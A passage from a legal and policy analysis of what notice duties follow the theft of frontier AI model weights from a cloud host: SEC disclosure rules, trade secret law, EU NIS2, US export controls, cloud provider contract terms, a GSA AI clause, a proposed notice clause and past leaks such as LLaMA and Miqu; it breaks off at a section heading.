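The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) incident disclosure rule, adopted in July 2023, requires a company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The disclosure goes under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which companies announce major events.

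The filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its actual or reasonably likely impact on the company. If the company doesn't know the impact yet, it files what it knows and amends the form later. Anyone can read the filing, including government customers, but the company doesn't have to name the model, the customers who use it or the host.

The rule covers incidents on systems that a company owns *or uses*, and in 2023 the SEC refused to exempt systems belonging to outside providers. A developer that rents a host's machines to run its own service clearly uses them. A developer that has licensed its model to the host and cannot access the account holding the weights would have only a weak argument that it does not use that system, because the account still holds the developer's information and supports a business that earns the developer revenue.

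The SEC also said that companies generally don't need to question their providers outside their regular channels of communication. A developer that hears nothing from its host therefore has no decision to make, and the four-day reporting period does not start.

### Which companies must file

Most of the large hosts, including Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle, have been publicly traded for years, and several of them also train their own models. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A private company normally has no duty under Item 1.05, however valuable its weights are.

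In April, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it significantly (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). They were responding to *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), in which SEC chair Paul Atkins invited the public to suggest changes to the main body of company disclosure rules. A joint petition on the SEC website also asks the SEC to repeal the matching requirement for foreign companies, which file on Form 6-K.

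The SEC does not appear to have acted on these requests by early December 2026. Its big autumn proposal concerns executive pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

### Is the theft material to the developer?

Anthropic started trading as a $1.5 trillion company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Investors are mainly paying for future sales of models that nobody else can offer, so a model's training cost understates what they could lose from a theft. If news of a theft lowered the company's value by just 1%, shareholders would lose $15 billion, whereas a frontier model that costs $500 million to train represents about 0.03% of that value.

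A developer could still argue that the theft is immaterial. Its service continues to run, and few large businesses would knowingly buy access to a stolen model. Models also lose their lead quickly. Anthropic's Fable 5 was new in June 2026, and the company was selling Fable 5.2 by December.

These reasons are persuasive for an old model, but for a current one they leave out much of what would worry an investor. A foreign competitor might use the weights to catch up, and customers might doubt that the developer can protect its next model. If someone removed the safeguards and used the copy in an attack, the developer could face lawsuits and new restrictions. These consequences count toward materiality even when nobody can put a figure on them. A listed developer that depends on selling access to its models should therefore expect to disclose the theft of its leading one. A company like Alphabet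 could more easily argue that such a theft isn't material, because it also has a huge advertising business.

### Is it material to the host?

The host has to consider whether the theft is material to its own investors. Losing another company's weights does not directly reduce the host's revenue, and a large host could probably pay substantial compensation without much effect on its financial results. The theft might still be material if it revealed a weakness affecting thousands of customers or put major government contracts at risk. A host that has invested in the developer, as Amazon has in Anthropic, also has to consider any fall in the value of its stake.

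If a small host depends on a few developers for its business, losing one of them could make the incident material. But a theft from one of the largest clouds could easily be material to the developer and not to the host, even though the host has nearly all the evidence. The host may disclose an immaterial incident voluntarily, and SEC staff have encouraged companies to do so under a different part of Form 8-K from the one used for material incidents.

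### Delay for national security

A company can postpone the filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can add another 30 days and, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, a final 60. After that, only the SEC can grant more time.

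Companies normally send requests to delay the public filing through the FBI, and must do so as soon as they decide that the incident is material. Under the Justice Department's guidelines, the danger has to come from the disclosure itself. A stolen model might help someone build a weapon, but that alone does not justify a delay, since the thief already has the model. A company would have a better case if investigators were watching the server that held the stolen copy and an announcement would prompt the thief to move the copy. The delay applies only to the public filing, so the host could still tell the developer privately.

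### Trade secret law

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Unpublished weights fit this definition well. The Act gives owners a right to sue over a theft but does not require them to register the weights or report the theft.

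An owner can store weights with a host without losing trade secret protection, provided it takes reasonable precautions such as encryption, access limits and a confidentiality agreement. If a developer let a host store its weights unencrypted, with no limits on who could open them, a court might decide after a theft that they were no longer a trade secret. The law does not require perfect security, so a successful break-in does not prove that the precautions were inadequate.

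A public leak is more serious because the weights stop being secret once they are widely known. The developer can still sue the thief, but it becomes much harder to take action against people who download the weights later. The Act generally reaches someone who acquires a secret only if that person knew or had reason to know that it was stolen. This gives the developer a practical reason to tell websites and other hosts about a theft quickly, since anyone who keeps distributing the file after a warning can hardly claim ignorance. The developer has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

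The Act does not require the host to tell the developer. The host may itself have a right to sue the thief, because the Act's definition of an owner includes a company that holds a licence to the secret.

### Europe's rule for cloud providers

The EU treats the theft of trade secrets as a reason to report. Its NIS2 directive, the main EU law on the security of important networks, requires cloud providers to notify national authorities of "significant" incidents. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024), formally Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, counts an incident as significant if it has caused, or is "capable of causing", the exfiltration of trade secrets. A host could therefore have to report an intrusion without proof that the intruder copied anything.

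However, the criterion appears to cover only the trade secrets "of the relevant entity", meaning the provider that would have to report. A host could therefore argue that the stolen weights were the developer's secret, not its own. The developer's best reply is that EU trade secret law treats anyone who lawfully controls a secret as its holder, which could include a host with a licence to run the model. This argument is weaker if the host only rented out storage.

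This dispute may not matter, because other criteria can also make an incident significant. One is that the incident causes, or could cause, the host a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. A large investigation could cost that much. ENISA's *Implementing Regulation*, a summary by the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes that each category of provider has additional criteria. Those for cloud providers appear to cover any suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of data related to the service. Hosted weights would probably count as such data, whoever owned them.

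Under NIS2, the host must send the national authority or its incident response team an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Providers must also, where appropriate, tell the recipients of their services about incidents likely to adversely affect those services. A developer that rents machines is a recipient, but copying its weights does not interrupt the service, so the developer could not count on being warned under this rule.

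### When theft is also an export

Under US export rules, sending controlled software or technology abroad can require a licence even if no physical object crosses the border. Showing it to a foreign person inside the United States can also count as an export. A thief who copies weights to a server in another country has exported them in the ordinary sense, but has broken export law only if the transfer needed a licence.

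The victim will not usually have committed the violation, because it did not send the file. It might still face questions if it left controlled files open to users abroad, because the government can impose civil penalties for many export violations without proving intent.

A company that thinks it may have violated export control rules can make a "voluntary self-disclosure" to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers controls on civilian technology with possible military uses. Disclosure can greatly reduce a penalty, while deliberately hiding a significant violation can increase it. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to disclose but no general duty to do so, and a company that was only the victim of a theft may have no violation to disclose.

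Export control rules require notice in a few cases. An export licence can include its own reporting conditions. Under ITAR, the State Department's rules on military technology, anyone who knows or has reason to know of a transfer of defense technical data to a prohibited country, such as China or Russia, must inform the department immediately. The rule does not mention theft, but its wording is broad enough that a company would be unwise to assume it excludes stolen data.

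### How the US controls weights now

For almost two years, American regulations contained a control on model weights that nobody enforced. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations to its list of controlled items, as entry 4E091. The state AI laws later used the same threshold. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect.

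The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the change removed entry 4E091. BIS also deleted the regulations' definition of "model weights", according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), an investor newsletter.

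The replacement restricts chips and access to them. For example, it now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. This could make it harder for a Chinese company to run a stolen frontier model at scale, but it does not require anyone to report the theft.

Unpublished commercial weights not on the control list probably fall into the export rules' residual class, whose items companies can send to most countries without a licence. Restrictions still apply to embargoed countries and certain users, including foreign military intelligence services. The repeal also weakens the argument that commercial weights are covered defense information under the Pentagon's safeguarding clause, which relied on the weights being export-controlled.

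#### The June 2026 orders

The Commerce Department can still control a particular model without listing it. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that specified exports need a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those Anthropic employs in the United States. Anthropic could not block foreign users alone at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

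Mayer Brown calls two parts of the order novel. The department treated the model itself as a controlled item, whereas the 2025 rule had covered only the weights, and it treated remote use of the model as an export. For years, companies had relied on BIS opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A thief who takes the weights receives the whole model, so the dispute over remote access does not matter when weights are stolen.

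A second letter on June 26 exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 the department withdrew the requirement for both model families, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

During those 18 days, Anthropic would have needed a licence to send Fable 5's weights to a foreign host. Mayer Brown's account of the order mentions no duty to report a theft, and a letter to one company probably could not bind the thief or a host that had never received it. Without Anthropic's public announcement, the host might not have known about the restriction. The government does not publish these letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and it often uses them before introducing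 broader public controls. A future letter could include a reporting condition, and a host would then need the developer to tell it about the condition.

### The example case

Assume that the developer and the host both have shares listed in the United States, that the stolen model is the developer's best, and that the host tells the developer about the theft at 10:00 on Tuesday.

Suppose that in version A the developer's executives conclude on Wednesday that the theft is material. The Form 8-K is then due by the following Tuesday, eight days after the host discovered the copying. A large host would probably decide that the theft is immaterial to its own investors and file nothing. The civilian agency, which might receive no notice under FedRAMP's new rule, could learn of the theft from press coverage of the developer's filing. It might not realize that the copy came from the government region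 it uses, because the filing does not have to include that detail.

Trade secret law adds no deadline. NIS2 probably does not apply, because the host offers this region only to US government customers. If the intruder had also copied the model from the host's European region and the host had noticed at the same time, the NIS2 early warning would probably be due by 09:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 09:00 on Thursday. Export law would not normally require a report, because the weights are not on any control list.

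In version B, the developer has a stronger case for delaying its public filing. If an announcement mentioned defense documents, a thief who had wanted only a commercial model might learn that the copy was worth much more. The developer would have to ask for the delay on Wednesday, when it decides that the theft is material.

Export law may also apply in version B, because the controlled defense documents could include technical data covered by ITAR. If the model can reproduce that data, the host should treat the weights as containing it and quickly find out where the outside server is. If the server is in China, the host should inform the State Department immediately. The developer should do the same if it knows both what the model was trained on and where the copy went.

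## What notice do contracts require among host, developer and government customer?

No general US or EU law clearly requires a host to tell a developer that someone has stolen the developer's commercial weights. The GDPR would if the weights counted as personal data, but regulators disagree about whether they do. Otherwise the developer must rely on its contract with the host. Of the three largest American clouds, only Google Cloud clearly promises notice in its standard terms when someone steals uploaded weights. Microsoft probably does too, while AWS appears to do so only if the weights contain personal data. These terms offer much less to a developer that licenses its model for the host to resell. A government customer has little contractual right to be told when someone steals a model it doesn't own.

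### AWS protects weights but promises no notice

In its standard Customer Agreement, AWS (2026) agrees to help protect "Your Content". The term means the software, data, text, audio, video and images that a customer transfers to AWS for storage or processing under its account, and any computational results the customer derives from them. It therefore covers weights that a developer uploads, which are data, and weights that it fine-tunes on AWS, which are computational results.

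The agreement does not explicitly require AWS to tell the customer about a security incident. It does require AWS to take "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help the customer secure its content, and a developer could argue that a warning is one of them, since it can't protect its remaining copies from a thief it doesn't know about. But the same agreement spells out other notices, such as 12 months before AWS discontinues an important feature and 90 days before it worsens a service guarantee. An arbitrator might well conclude that AWS left out notice of theft on purpose.

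AWS must also tell a customer about any "legal requirement or order" to disclose its content, unless the law forbids such notice. This could indirectly help a developer if the Pentagon used the defense clauses to obtain machine images containing its weights. If such a clause counts as a legal requirement, the developer would learn of the request and could ask why it was made.

AWS puts its promise to report incidents in a separate data processing addendum. Under its Service Terms, AWS (2026) applies this addendum only when a customer processes "Customer Data", as the addendum defines it. In the version for its European sovereign cloud, AWS (2025) limits that term to personal data the customer uploads. In an older guide to the general version, AWS also describes the addendum as applying when customers process personal data, whichever country's data protection law governs.

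A developer that runs its own chatbot in a rented AWS account will probably keep users' records there along with the model weights. If an intruder reached those records, AWS would have to notify the developer, which could then ask about the weights. If the account held only weights, the developer would first have to show that the weights were personal data.

The sovereign cloud version excludes "unsuccessful" incidents, in which nobody gained access to customer data or to the equipment storing it. That exclusion doesn't cover an intruder who enters a server holding both weights and user records. But the main definition requires harm to the personal data, such as unauthorized access or loss. If AWS finds from the logs that the intruder opened only the weights, it could decide that it owes no notice.

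### Google Cloud covers all customer data

Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* defines a "Data Incident" as a breach of Google's security that leads to the loss or alteration of customer data, or to unauthorized access or disclosure, on systems Google controls. Personal data is only one part of customer data, so weights don't have to be personal data to be covered. The exact definition of customer data depends on the product and the customer's agreement. A 2020 version of the terms, *Data Processing and Security Terms (Customers)*, defined it by default as data the customer provides through the services under its account, which clearly includes uploaded weights.

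Google must notify the customer "promptly and without undue delay" after becoming aware of an incident, with no deadline in hours. The notice must describe the incident, the affected resources, Google's response and anything the customer should do. Google can send what it knows first and add the rest later. It has no duty to examine the data to determine which laws apply, so the developer would have to determine whether a stolen model contained controlled government information.

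Some Google products have different terms. On Bare Metal Solution, where a customer rents physical servers, Google disclaims responsibility for logging, monitoring and all security except physical security. Google owes notice only once it becomes aware of an incident, and it might never learn of a theft over the network. When Google's engineers work inside a customer's own systems, the term "Data Incident" covers only personal data. If an engineer leaked a developer's weights while helping to set up a training system, the notice clause might therefore not apply.

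Google also owes notice only to its own customer. If a smaller host rents machines from Google and stores a developer's model on them, Google will notify the smaller host. The addendum requires that host to pass the notice on if it handles personal data for someone else, but has no similar rule for weights. The developer therefore needs its own contract with the smaller host to require notice.

### Microsoft and the 72-hour figure

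Microsoft (2026) sets out its duties in a Data Protection Addendum that covers customer data, professional services data and personal data. It has long defined customer data to include software and files that a customer provides through an online service, so uploaded weights probably qualify. The duty to notify begins when Microsoft "becomes aware" of a breach of security that leads to events such as unauthorized access, according to the clause quoted in *What “72 Hours” Actually Commits Microsoft To* (Sharp, 2026).

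The addendum has traditionally required notice "promptly and without undue delay". The familiar 72-hour figure comes from Microsoft's public guidance on handling breaches. That guidance leaves some room for delay, because Microsoft also considers whether notifying one customer would increase the risk to others. This concern is reasonable, since an intruder reading the developer's email could see the warning and then hide evidence or attack someone else. But the exception could also keep a developer waiting while Microsoft protects its other customers.

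An older edition of Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* excludes Azure AI services that customers run in containers on their own dedicated hardware, where Microsoft would have little chance of seeing a theft. Microsoft changes these terms fairly often. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reported one revision in May, and Microsoft lists another edition from November, so a developer has to check which edition its subscription incorporates.

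| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered by the promise of notice | Personal data the customer uploads | All customer data | Customer data, professional services data and personal data |
| Does it cover uploaded weights? | Only if they are personal data | Yes | Probably |
| Trigger | Breach of AWS's security affecting that data | Breach of Google's security affecting that data | Breach of security affecting that data |
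| Deadline after becoming aware | Without undue delay | Promptly and without undue delay | Promptly and without undue delay; 72 hours in guidance |
| Exclusions that could matter | Failed attacks | Special terms for bare metal servers and consulting work | AI containers on the customer's own hardware |

The AWS column uses the sovereign cloud addendum. Both the AWS and Google terms require notice only if the host's own security failed. If a thief logs in with the developer's stolen password, the host can argue that its security worked as designed. AWS also makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, unless AWS caused the problem by breaching the agreement.

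### When the host resells the model

The answer changes when a developer licenses its model to a host that sells access to it, as on Amazon Bedrock. AWS's definition of "Your Content" covers material a customer transfers "in connection with your AWS account". On Bedrock, the weights are held in AWS's deployment account, not the developer's, and the developer provided them under a separate licence as a supplier rather than as a customer. Google's 2020 wording has a similar effect because it refers to data a customer provides under its own account.

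The agency that uses the model can't easily claim the weights as its own content either, because its content is the prompts and files it sends and the answers it gets back. The weights are part of the service or what AWS calls "Third-Party Content". So a thief who copies only the commercial weights could take something that neither company's standard customer terms protect.

If an agency fine-tunes a model on its own documents through Bedrock, the new weights are arguably a computational result and therefore part of the agency's content. If so, the agency would have a better contractual claim to protection than the developer whose model makes up most of the file. But the standard AWS terms would still not include a general promise to notify the agency.

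### Negotiated hosting agreements

Large developers don't have to accept standard terms. AWS's documents allow for another agreement between AWS and the customer, and a company that rents billions of dollars' worth of computing has the bargaining power to negotiate one. That agreement, or the licence under which a host resells a model, may contain a strict notice clause.

Outsiders can sometimes read these contracts in securities filings, because a listed company generally has to file a contract on which its business substantially depends. This rule can cover a listed developer or a host such as CoreWeave, which rents computing to OpenAI and Microsoft. But the SEC lets companies black out terms that are not material and that they treat as confidential. If a filed contract shows no notice deadline, the contract may not have one, or the company may have blacked it out.

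Confidentiality clauses normally forbid the host to disclose the developer's secrets and require it to protect them, but only some also require it to report unauthorized disclosure. Even then, the parties could disagree about whether "disclosure" covers a case where an intruder opened the weights but there is no sign that they were copied.

### What a broken promise is worth

A notice clause is worth less if the host would owe little for breaching it. AWS's standard agreement excludes liability for "the value of your content" and for lost profits. It also caps total liability at what the customer paid during the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to the claim.

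Storing a one-terabyte model costs only a few hundred dollars a year at list prices. If a thief took the model from a storage service and no other service was involved, the liability cap could limit the developer's recovery to about that amount. The cap would be higher if the thief took the weights from a rented machine running the model, because those machines cost far more. AWS lifts these limits for EU customers of its Luxembourg company if AWS was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

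### The government's 2026 clause for AI purchases

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies use, drafted its own AI clause in 2026. The title of its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), suggested that the clause would protect the systems themselves. The second draft, published in the Federal Register (2026) on June 17, has a more accurate title, which refers to safeguarding data *within* large language model systems.

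GSA released the final text of clause 552.239-7001 at the end of September, with an effective date of October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Like DoD's recent changes to the DFARS, the clause is a class deviation. It remains GSA policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts but don't have to.

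GSA's AI contract clause applies when the government buys a product that has a language model as a material feature and that receives or produces government data. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, GSA planned to add the clause in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including a host's standard terms.

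#### Seventy-two hours from what?

PubK Group said the June draft required notice of incidents within 72 hours. Wiley says the final clause requires the contractor to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a "material violation" of the clause. A theft is not automatically a violation, because an intruder can break into a system whose owner followed every rule. But a contractor that left an administrator's account poorly protected might have violated the clause, even if the intruder took only commercial weights.

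The wording also leaves unclear when the 72 hours start. Read literally, "within 72 hours of a material violation" could mean that they start when the violation occurs, even if nobody knows about it yet. Since a contractor can't report a violation it hasn't found, an agency would probably accept notice within 72 hours of discovery.

A separate seven-day notice requirement covers changes that materially weaken a model's safeguards, increase its bias or degrade its answers. Copying the weights does none of these. If the intruder also altered the stored model, the contractor might have to report that change.

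#### Does it protect the model?

The clause protects government data, which probably doesn't include commercial weights. The law firm Alston & Bird summarized the June definition as everything the government submits to the model and everything the model generates under the contract. In the final version, GSA narrowed the definition of outputs to exclude third-party proprietary data and "Background Data", which includes intellectual property that existed before the contract or was developed independently of it.

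The exclusion benefits developers in another way. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) counted the draft's protection of background data among the safeguards for contractors, along with limits on how much they must reveal about trade secrets. These terms stop the government from taking a developer's property, but they don't require anyone to report its theft.

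Fine-tuned weights might receive more protection. The June draft gave the government ownership of custom developments, according to PubK Group, and a model trained on an agency's documents could count as one. The final clause defines "Government Usage Context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. Fine-tuned weights could meet that definition if questioning the model could reveal an agency's unpublished activities. As under FedRAMP's rules, the training documents are a simpler basis for notice.

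#### Which companies must follow it

The June draft would have applied much further down the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that it covered developers, operators, integrators and service providers that might have no contract with the government. Nvidia objected in its comments, which Will quotes: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

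GSA largely accepted this. A contractor must now pass the clause to a subcontractor that develops, deploys or operates the model only if that subcontractor also handles government data. A host that runs the model will normally meet this condition. A developer that licenses out the weights but never receives prompts will not, so the clause gives it no duty to the agency and no right to be notified by the host.

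The developer is in a better position when it holds the government contract itself and rents machines from the host. It must use its best efforts to vet and oversee its subcontractors, and must document that work. A violation on the host's machines could become the developer's own, so the developer has a strong reason to demand prompt notice from the host.

### What developers promise their customers

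Developers' promises to customers also centre on the customers' data. A developer that handles a customer's personal data under the GDPR must commit by contract to helping the customer with breach notices. This commitment covers prompts and uploaded files, but not the theft of the developer's commercial weights unless they contain the customer's data.

An agency that buys a model through a host may have no contract with the developer, and it cannot enforce the developer's rights against the host. AWS's agreement, for example, creates almost no rights for anyone who hasn't signed it. Even if AWS and a developer had agreed to notify each other, the agency would still depend on one of them choosing to tell it. An agency that wants notice of stolen weights should ask for a separate promise in its own order.

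### A notice clause for weights

A clause written for model weights could read as follows:

1. "Weights" means the learned numbers of any model that the developer supplies to the host, in whole or in part and in any format. It includes every copy and backup, every version that anyone has trained further, and any separate file that stores the changes.
2. The host must notify the developer's named security contact within 24 hours after any of its security staff has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has accessed, copied, altered or disclosed the weights without permission, or that the host has lost a device holding them. The host does not need proof. A notice is not an admission of fault.
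3. The first notice must identify the model and state what the host knows about the time, the method and where any copy went. The host must send new facts every 24 hours until it has finished investigating.
4. The host must immediately preserve the logs, system images and network records that could show who reached the weights and where copies went. It must keep them for two years and let the developer examine the relevant parts.
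5. Either company may give information about the incident to regulators, law enforcement agencies and affected government customers. The developer may also warn companies that might receive or run a stolen copy. No other confidentiality term prevents this.
6. If a law or government order forbids part of a notice, the host must send the rest on time, ask permission to send the part it withheld, and send that part as soon as it lawfully can.
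7. The host must obtain the same promises from any company that stores weights for it.
8. If the host gives notice late, it must pay an agreed sum for each day of delay. Its general limits on liability do not apply to this payment.

The first part avoids an argument about whether weights are data, software or personal information. It covers partial files because a thief might take a model in pieces. It also covers fine-tuned versions, though the government customer that supplied the training data may not want the developer to know that its private version exists. The host can usually deal with this by telling the developer that someone has taken a version of its model, without naming the agency or handing over a file that may contain controlled information.

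The second part applies on suspicion because an intruder may have deleted the logs that would prove a theft. Hosts will object that many of the alarms they investigate are false, and FedRAMP accepted a similar complaint when it dropped its requirement to report merely potential harm. But a private call to one developer is less work than a report to several agencies, and "reasonable grounds" excludes routine port scans and failed logins. Using a named contact reduces the risk that an intruder reading the company's ordinary email will see the warning. The delivery method also matters because AWS's standard terms let it give contractual notices by posting them on its website.

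A 24-hour deadline for notifying the developer is longer than the defense and FedRAMP deadlines, which can be an hour or less. A host that can meet those deadlines can also notify the developer within 24 hours, even if it can't yet answer the questions in the third part.

The fourth part uses the two-year period from CISA's proposed rule, rather than the defense clauses' 90 days, because stolen weights might appear online many months after the theft. Without the old logs, the developer might be unable to tell whether the copy came from this host or another. The developer's access covers only the relevant parts because it has to exclude other customers' records.

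#### Permission to speak

AWS's standard agreement shows why the fifth part is necessary. It requires customers to keep AWS's confidential information secret until five years after the agreement ends, and that information could easily include a private notice about a break-in. The clause has no exception for reports to regulators. It also bars customers from making public statements about their use of the services.

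A legal duty to report would almost certainly override these terms, but they might bar a voluntary report. A developer might worry that it would breach its contract by alerting CISA before the critical infrastructure rule takes effect, or by warning other hosts to look for a stolen copy. It shouldn't need a legal opinion before doing either.

The sixth part can't override a lawful secrecy order. If the theft happened in a classified region, the host might be allowed to reveal only that someone had copied a certain model, not where or from whose system, and sometimes it could reveal nothing. The host would then have to keep asking for permission to disclose. Its later notice would help the developer explain to a regulator why the developer's own report was so late.

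The seventh part deals with chains of providers like the one in the Fireworks breaches. Hosts will resist the eighth part most. A fixed daily payment avoids having to prove how much damage an extra day caused, which would be very hard for a stolen model. A host that would refuse unlimited liability might agree to a modest sum.

### How a contract deadline can use up the developer's time

Suppose the contract in version A of the example case gives the host 72 hours from its discovery at 09:00 on Monday to notify the developer, and the host waits until the deadline, 09:00 on Thursday, to send its notice. Suppose also that a law gives the developer 72 hours to report the theft, as CISA's proposed rule might if the host's machines counted as the developer's system. The time the developer has left to report depends on when the law's 72-hour period begins.

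| The developer's 72 hours start with | Developer's deadline | Time left after the host's notice |
|---|---|---|
| The host's discovery, 09:00 Monday | 09:00 Thursday | None |
| An informal call from the host, 10:00 Tuesday | 10:00 Friday | 25 hours |
| The host's formal notice, 09:00 Thursday | 09:00 Sunday | 72 hours |

The first row applies only if the law treats the host's knowledge as the developer's. Courts sometimes do this when one company acts as another's agent. AWS's agreement makes that less likely by stating that neither company is the other's agent. A developer that has promised its own customers notice within 72 hours of a *supplier's* discovery could face the same problem.

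The second row is the easiest to overlook. The host's account manager might phone to say that a thief seems to have taken the weights and that a formal letter will follow. If the legal deadline runs from when a company "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred, the call may be enough to start it, and a developer that waits for the letter will lose almost two of its three days.

Most of the developer's statutory deadlines depend on what the developer itself knows, so the third row is the most likely. In that case, the developer has its full 72 hours, but the regulator might not hear about the theft until Sunday, six days after the host discovered it.

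Under the 24-hour clause, the host would have to notify the developer by 09:00 on Tuesday. In the first situation, the developer would then have 48 hours left to report. If its reporting period instead began when it received the notice, its report would be due by 09:00 on Friday, two days earlier than under the 72-hour contract.

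## Should exposure of weights trigger a reporting duty of its own?

A contract can require a cloud host to warn the developer, but it binds only the companies that sign it and does not alert the government when someone steals a dangerous model. The laws that might require a report to the government depend on what else the server held, who buys the service, or whether anybody gets hurt. Congress could require a report whenever the weights of a powerful model are exposed. It does not appear to have done so, and the federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly address other issues. Past incidents offer some support for a narrow duty, because companies have largely decided for themselves whom to tell.

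### Two leaks of weights

In March 2023, a week after Meta began offering its LLaMA weights to approved researchers, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and the files spread. Meta asked some websites to remove copies. In June, after the weights had been available to anyone for three months, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks.

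Mistral AI, a French developer, had a similar experience in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled Mistral's. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. The copy was watermarked, and someone had rounded its weights to make the file smaller. Mensch did not demand its removal but suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

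No law then in force clearly required either company to report its leak. In both cases the weights probably came from someone who had received them legitimately, which may be why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found no confirmed theft. Neither company could have hidden the leak for long, since the files were on public websites. A thief who keeps a model for private use leaves no such public evidence, so the public record probably includes a smaller share of skilled thefts than of careless leaks.

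The Fireworks breaches of October 2026 are the closest real parallel to the example case, because the intruders reached customers' unfinished models on a host's machines. Fireworks told its customers, but the state laws under which Uber made its breach filings would not have required a filing about the models.

### Two breaches that did not reach weights

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied employees' discussions of the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker had not entered the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data. It also did not tell the FBI, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

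OpenAI may well have been right that it had no duty to report to anyone. But it was judging for itself whether a foreign government was involved, and intelligence agencies are better able to judge that.

The second breach involved Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced a limited test release. They kept using it regularly, though apparently not for hacking. Bloomberg revealed the access on April 21, and Anthropic said it was investigating. The forum members could send prompts to the model, but this did not give them its weights, so SB 53's clause on stolen weights would not have applied even if they had injured someone.

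The public learned of both breaches from journalists, 15 months after OpenAI told its staff in one case and within weeks in the other.

### Could anyone act on a report?

A sceptic can argue that reporting an exposure comes too late to help. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, noted in a 2024 report on open models that developers cannot take weights back once they are widely available. Copies of LLaMA, for example, kept circulating after Meta requested their removal. If every theft ended that way, reporting it would do little more than create a record.

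But a theft does not have to become a public leak. For the first hours or days, the only stolen copy may sit on one rented server, which police can try to seize and its owner can disconnect. Even after the copy spreads, the government can prepare for what the model can do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, CISA can press the operators of power grids and hospitals to install security updates sooner.

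The harm may also come much later than the theft. A stolen copy remains dangerous until defenses improve or equally capable models are free to download, which could take months or years. That delay would give the government time to act, but only if it knew about the theft before the first injury, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft until after an injury.

Government agencies do pass on what they learn. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the September 2026 warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI about distillation, which does not involve stealing weights. The agencies could issue a similar warning about a method of stealing weights if a victim had told them about it.

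### Would other developers check their own systems?

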